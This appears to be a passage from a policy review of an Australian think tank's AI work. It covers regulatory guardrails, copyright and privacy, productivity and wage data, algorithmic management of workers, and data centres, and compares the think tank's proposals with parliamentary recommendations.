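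The AIIA accepted narrow rules for high-risk uses, including recruitment software and AI that controls water, gas or electricity supplies. When the government published its proposed guardrails in September 2024, the AIIA (2024) welcomed them and urged ministers to put them in place before the next election. A month later, in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024), the AIIA still supported clear, risk-based rules but asked for enough flexibility to let the industry grow.

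### What became of the proposals

For more than a year after Guiao's submission, policy moved towards regulation. The Australian Government accepted in its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harm in some high-risk settings, and promised to consider mandatory safeguards. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) then set out the safeguards for consultation. In November 2024 the Senate committee recommended the strongest option, a dedicated law covering the whole economy. It wanted the law to define high-risk AI by general principles, with a list of examples that included large language models. In their *Dissenting report*, the committee's two Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, agreed that AI was a great challenge for public policy but did not want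 rules that would limit its opportunities.

The government then changed course. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 contained no new AI regulation. In April, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed in its reply to the senators that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks. It set aside A$29.8 million over four years for the AI Safety Institute, which will advise ministers and regulators but "will not be a regulator". This is close to what the Productivity Commission had recommended. Industry opposition alone does not explain the change, since the AIIA had asked for the guardrails to be adopted quickly.

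Guiao's proposal on training data got furthest in the Senate. The committee recommended that developers disclose the copyrighted works in their training data, and that they license and pay for them. His proposal had also covered personal information. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, Pocock complained that Google, Meta and Amazon had not been forthcoming with the committee itself. The government's reply in April did not commit to compulsory disclosure.

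Creators did better on copyright, where the government ruled out a text and data mining exception that the Productivity Commission had hoped might help AI developers. The government was also consulting on licensing and on a cheaper way to pursue small claims. The decision keeps creators' existing rights but does not pay them. It may also have little effect on the largest models, because companies train most of them overseas, where Australian copyright law may not apply. The government made further announcements on copyright and an Office of AI in July 2026.

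The main privacy change takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to explain in their privacy policies what personal information they use in largely automated decisions that affect people's rights or interests. This is useful to someone who has been refused a loan by a computer, for example. The change does not address Guiao's main concern, which was companies training AI on information that people had given them for other reasons. The government was still considering whether to let people request an explanation of how such a decision was made. It was also still drafting the legal framework it had promised after Robodebt for automated decisions in its own services.

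None of the Senate committee's 13 recommendations dealt with his call for oversight of industry-funded bodies. The government now describes the National AI Centre as its leading body for helping industry benefit from AI, and has assigned it more guidance and training to deliver.

There is no risk register or general moratorium either, but the government has acted against some uses of AI. In 2024 it introduced a bill to restrict misleading election material and require labels on content altered with AI. The bill did not become law, and ministers said they would wait for a parliamentary inquiry into the 2025 election before considering any changes. A government taskforce found that AI had not interfered with the running of that election and had probably not affected trust in the result, so the widespread manipulation that Guiao feared had not occurred by then.

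The closest thing to Guiao's moratorium is a promise to use app stores and search engines to restrict access to "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. Guiao had not mentioned these apps among the worst uses of AI. A register drawn up in 2023 could easily have left them out too, and would have needed regular revision to be of much use. Another parliamentary select committee on AI was sitting in October 2026.

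## Its research on AI at work and on who gains from the AI boom

In 2020 the Centre for Future Work argued that Australian employers were automating too slowly. It later made its most detailed case for regulating AI at work to a parliamentary inquiry, which then recommended several of the same measures. By late 2026 the Institute's senior economists were warning that AI would pay for itself only by replacing workers. The Centre and the economists agree that technology alone does not determine who benefits, and that much depends on the law and on workers' bargaining power.

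### Too few robots

Stanford (2020), in *The Robots are NOT Coming*, responded to the fear that machines would soon take over as many as half of all jobs. Jim Stanford, then the Centre's director, reasoned that if machines were replacing people across the economy, businesses would be buying more equipment, and output per worker would be rising fast. He checked this against eight indicators, most of them from the Australian Bureau of Statistics, and found the opposite:

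- Business investment in machinery and equipment averaged 7.5% of GDP from 1960 to 1990, but only 3.75% from 2017.
- Business spending on research and software peaked at 2% of GDP in 2008 and had slipped to 1.75% by 2019.
- The amount of machinery and equipment per worker, after inflation, fell 6% from its 2014 peak.
- Output per worker fell by almost 0.4% a year for three years, after growing by about 2% a year in the postwar decades.
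- Australia had 83 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2017. The world average a year later was 99, and Singapore and South Korea had around 800.

Most new jobs between 2014 and 2019 were in industries that did little research. The five private industries that spent the most on research, relative to their size, added 236,000 jobs. Other private industries added 526,000, many of them in construction and hospitality. Health, education and public administration added 594,000.

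Stanford thought this was bad for workers. Better equipment lets each person produce more, which makes higher wages possible, and without it more people end up in insecure, badly paid service jobs. He wanted tax breaks for businesses only if they invested, public money alongside private capital, and a larger manufacturing industry. Full employment policies and shorter working hours could make up for any jobs lost to the machines.

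His figures make a strong case that automation had not caused mass unemployment by 2019, but a weaker one that more robots would have produced better jobs. Stanford noted that Germany, Japan and South Korea had many robots, low unemployment and rising wages, but those countries also have large export industries, and Australia had recently lost its car factories, which used many robots. His indicators also track the spread of machines better than the spread of AI. A firm that subscribes to an AI service buys no robots and little equipment, and the subscription is a running cost, so AI could spread quickly without much effect on the investment figures.

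### The 2026 warnings about jobs

In October 2026 The Point accused governments of "backing AI built to replace workers" in the headline of an article by Richard Denniss. The following week, its article *'Not an unintended consequence': Mass unemployment is the AI business model* quoted him on what Parliament should do. Denniss said that if AI companies really are worth a trillion dollars, a lot is about to happen very fast and Australia is not ready, and that if they are not worth that much, the country should not let them rush it. His argument holds whether or not the companies' forecasts are right, but for the same reason a government cannot use it to decide how much to prepare, or how soon.

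Greg Jericho, the Institute's chief economist, was less guarded in *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time*, a speech to social scientists in November. He said AI "must replace labour costs, and increase profits, or it's a dud" (Jericho, 2026). As evidence, he cited a 500% rise over two years in the annual value of building work started in the AI sector. He thought nobody would spend that much just to help people do the jobs they already have.

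A sixfold increase suggests that investors expect large returns, but it does not show how they will earn them. A data centre could also make money by selling new services or taking customers from rivals, and the investors may be wrong. Jericho went further, saying AI would "inevitably" raise profits by exploiting workers and customers, but the building figures are not evidence for that.

He had better evidence on wages. In the 20 years before 1991, productivity grew 43% and real hourly wages 41%. Since then, productivity has grown 56% and real hourly earnings 42%. If pay had kept up with productivity after 1991, it would now be about 10% higher.

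Jericho used the gap to question who will benefit from AI, but most of the slowdown in wage growth came from slower productivity growth. On his figures, taking the later period as 35 years, productivity growth fell from about 1.8% a year to 1.3%, and real wage growth fell from 1.7% to 1.0%. If wage growth would otherwise have slowed by as much as productivity growth, the productivity slowdown accounts for roughly 0.5 points of the 0.7-point fall in wage growth. Stanford's old complaint about weak productivity still matters at least as much as Jericho's about how employers share the proceeds.

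The Institute's emphasis has changed. Stanford saw "little risk" that robots would put many Australians out of work, whereas Denniss and Jericho think the purpose of AI investment is to replace workers. The two views are compatible because Stanford was describing the economy up to 2019, while the later warnings are about what a new investment boom may do. Stanford also said that higher productivity did not guarantee higher pay, which is Jericho's main point.

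The Centre for Future Work has published a more sceptical view of the job losses. In *The high road, the low road*, published in June 2026, David Peetz, an emeritus professor and research fellow at the Centre, warned that firms may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway, and that technology companies benefit when investors believe in mass layoffs. He thought new jobs might replace the old ones if AI lowered prices and people spent the savings elsewhere. He saw AI's effect on working conditions as the main reason to regulate it.

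### How software manages workers

The Centre's June 2024 submission to a House of Representatives inquiry into the digital transformation of workplaces also dealt mainly with working conditions. Macdonald and Heap focused on algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, roster, monitor and rate workers.

Macdonald and Heap first discussed software that predicts what employees will do. Workday, a widely used personnel system, can compare an employee's behaviour with records of other staff, past and present. If the comparison suggests that she will leave soon, her manager may decide not to promote her, even if neither of them knows what the prediction is based on. Being passed over could also drive her to leave, which would make the software look accurate. If earlier managers favoured men, a system trained on their decisions will tend to favour men too. Macdonald and Heap cited an IBM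 survey in which more than 70% of organisations using AI had taken no steps to reduce unintended bias.

Software can also monitor workers more closely than a supervisor could, by recording their keystrokes, eye movements and time between tasks. Employers can use the data to cut pauses and set faster targets. Researchers have linked intensive monitoring in call centres, which adopted it early, to anxiety, poor sleep and repetitive strain injuries.

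Automated rosters create a different problem for workers. A shop that can forecast its customers hour by hour can call staff in only when it is busy, which leaves them with irregular shifts and less predictable pay. In home care, an app can schedule visits so that the provider pays for as little time as possible between clients. Parents and carers often depend on managers to adjust their rosters, but Macdonald and Heap reported that managers in shops, banks and care services may feel unable to overrule the system.

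They described those reports as anecdotal. Apart from the Centre's 2018 survey, nearly all their other evidence came from existing research, much of it from overseas. Their main source on call centres was a report written for an American union, the Communications Workers of America. A literature review like this can show that a harm is real and how it happens, but not how many Australian workers suffer from it or whether AI does them more harm than good overall, particularly as the submission was written to cover the risks.

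### Gaps in the law, and the remedy

The submission is more specific about the law. Employers must generally consult staff about major changes, but only after deciding to make them, and an employer might not consider new software a major change. Many rights under the Fair Work Act, the main federal employment law, do not extend to contractors. Safety law requires employers to remove risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but a worker will struggle to prove that a program made her ill if nobody can explain how it works. The Privacy Act exempts most small businesses and largely exempts other private employers' handling of employee records, which are the data these systems use.

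Macdonald and Heap thought amending these laws would not be enough. They wanted all AI at work to count as high-risk, and workers and their representatives to help decide whether to introduce it.

The submission's presumption of high risk makes sense for hiring, promotion and dismissal, where a mistake can deprive someone of her livelihood and the employer has most of the information. It makes less sense for routine tools. The submission defines AI to include any engineered system that uses computational techniques "to perform or automate tasks", which could describe a payroll spreadsheet. Software that optimises business processes would count as high-risk until someone showed that it had no potential to affect workers badly, and nobody could show that about any tool. The wording also shifts between "high risk" and "potentially high risk", a difference that would matter a good deal to a business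 trying to comply.

### What the committee recommended

Parliament of Australia's *The Future of Work* (2025) contains the committee's 21 recommendations, many of them close to the Centre's proposals.

| The Centre's proposal, June 2024 | The committee's recommendation, January 2025 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all AI at work as high-risk | Classify AI used for employment purposes, such as hiring, pay and dismissal, as high-risk | Mostly |
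| Tell workers where AI is in use | Make organisations disclose it to current and prospective workers | Yes |
| Do not let employers use the technology as a defence | Keep employers liable for decisions made with AI | Yes |
| Keep humans in command of decisions that significantly affect workers | Ban final decisions by AI without human oversight | Mostly |
| Use AI only if workers can understand its decisions | Create a legal right to an explanation | Partly |
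| Limit data collection and require consent | Ban the sale and high-risk use of workers' data | Partly |
| Give employers a duty to reduce discrimination and safety risks | Extend equality duties and write a safety code for AI | Mostly |
| Give workers a part in the decision to adopt AI | Strengthen the duty to consult before, during and after a change | Partly |
| Let unions inspect AI systems and bargain over their use | No equivalent | No |

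The committee did not fully meet the Centre's central demand, because an employer who has to consult workers can still go ahead over their objections. The Centre wanted workers to have more say than that, though it did not specify whether they could veto a system. The committee also left out union inspections and bargaining rights, which would have moved the most power from managers to workers.

The matches do not prove that the Centre influenced the committee. The inquiry's terms of reference already included surveillance, rostering, discrimination and workers' ability to organise, so anyone who responded to them would have discussed many of the same issues. Macdonald and Heap took their rule on automated decisions from European data protection law, and the committee named a European model for its right to an explanation, so both may have borrowed from Europe. The committee also told the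 government to adopt the mandatory guardrails, which the industry department had drafted. Stronger evidence of influence would be the committee adopting a proposal that only the Centre had made, or acknowledging that the submission had changed its mind.

The Australian Government (2026) replied in March, 14 months after the report. By then it had dropped the guardrails. It promised to help workers retrain and listed existing programs, including one million free places in a short online AI course. It was also preparing guidance with unions on how agencies should consult public servants about AI, but that guidance will not help workers in private companies.

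The government relied on a 2025 study by its agency Jobs and Skills Australia to judge AI's likely effect on jobs. The agency estimated that generative AI could assist with about 55% of the tasks people do at work and automate 13%. Those estimates were for the tools of the time. AI models have improved a great deal since, so they could probably automate more than 13% of tasks now.

### The argument over a "light touch"

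On 9 April 2026, the Centre for Future Work held a symposium on AI and decent work with RMIT University's Business and Human Rights Centre. Snell opened it with *Workers’ rights and the AI jobs debate*, calling AI "fundamentally a tool of management" and complaining that arguments about the number of jobs had crowded out discussion of workers' rights.

In *Government light touch regulation*, Macdonald thought "hands off" described the government's policy better than "light touch". She listed five earlier consultations and inquiries on AI and automated decisions, and said that the forum of unions and employers convened by the workplace minister in late April looked like starting again. The government had promised in its National AI Plan that reviews of existing law would deal with AI at work. But Macdonald found no mention of AI in the terms of reference for either the review of recent industrial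 relations changes or the parliamentary inquiry into the National Employment Standards, the minimum conditions for employees. This is her strongest point, because the House committee had asked for a review of those standards in light of new technology.

She also argued that Australia would not benefit from AI unless people trusted it. In an international survey, 56% of Australians disagreed that current regulation was adequate, compared with an average of 38%. But most Australians already use AI despite distrusting it, so a government that mainly wants them to adopt it has less reason to regulate. The case for protecting workers does not depend on trust, since many cannot refuse the software their employer chooses.

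Peetz tried to persuade employers as well as the government. He distinguished firms on a "high road", which use AI to improve their products and hope to grow, from those on a "low road", which use it to manage with fewer people. In a four-country survey he cited, 26% of firms expected AI to reduce their own workforce and 11% expected an increase, although Australian firms were fairly evenly split. He argued that high-road firms do better when they involve their workers, who want productive systems because these make their jobs safer and raise their pay.

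The evidence Peetz offered is old. Three of his sources on workers' involvement date from 1980, 1986 and 1992. A fourth, from 2017, found that German manufacturing workers with more exposure to robots were more likely to keep their jobs. Peetz connected this to works councils, which give German employees a legal say over new technology, but other features of German industry could also explain the association. The government's reply to the House committee cites more relevant support for him, from OECD case studies of workplace AI projects in which people often credited consultation with workers as an important reason for success.

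Even so, involving workers may not be profitable for every firm. Peetz cited a theory that employers with some power over wages can maximise profits by hiring fewer people and accepting the vacancies. Such a firm might profit from overworking its staff, and would need a legal reason to stop. Peetz therefore wanted to revive the mandatory guardrails and back them with heavy penalties. He also proposed workplace committees to give staff a say, ethics committees with outside experts, and audits of a sample of the AI software that companies sell to employers.

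According to *Which Way Forward?*, the Centre for Future Work's summary of the symposium, the legal scholar Jake Goldenfein argued that most organisations would not know how to measure AI's productivity gains against the costs of introducing it. He wanted buyers to plan how they would evaluate a system, with workers' help, when they bought it. If he is right, employers who announce savings from AI are often guessing, and Peetz's claim that consultation improves the results will be equally hard to test.

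### Data centres and the promised gains

Jericho doubts that the building boom will do much for most Australians. In *Will the data centre "boom" make us better off?*, Blackman (2026) introduced an August podcast with him by contrasting surging company profits with stagnant living standards. They also discussed an exemption that would let data centres in Queensland and the Northern Territory run on coal and gas. The headline of Jericho's *Guardian Australia* column that day included the prediction "lots of noisy, energy-hungry datacentres and not much else".

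The Productivity Commission has been more hopeful, estimating that AI would probably raise productivity by at least 2.3% over the next decade, equivalent to A$116 billion more in GDP. In its reply to the House committee, the government called such estimates highly uncertain because they depend on how much of the economy AI affects and how much it improves each task.

Jericho and the Commission could both be right. GDP counts everything produced in Australia, including profits that go to foreign owners, so a data centre owned by an American company could add to GDP without adding nearly as much to Australians' incomes. Workers' share of the A$116 billion would depend on their pay, which has lagged behind productivity since 1991. Building data centres can also push up prices for everyone else by creating heavy demand for builders and materials. Jericho said in November that the Reserve Bank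 regarded data centres as the main source of excess demand in the economy.

Denniss wanted a public debate about where data centres go, how companies build them and what they are for. The Greens have gone further, calling for a moratorium on new data centres until there are enforceable standards for energy and water use.

The Senate opened an inquiry into AI and data centres on 13 May 2026. According to Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres* (2026), it covers the growth of the industry, its use of energy and water, and the government's deals with global AI companies. A web search found no submission from the Institute, which is only weak evidence that it did not make one.
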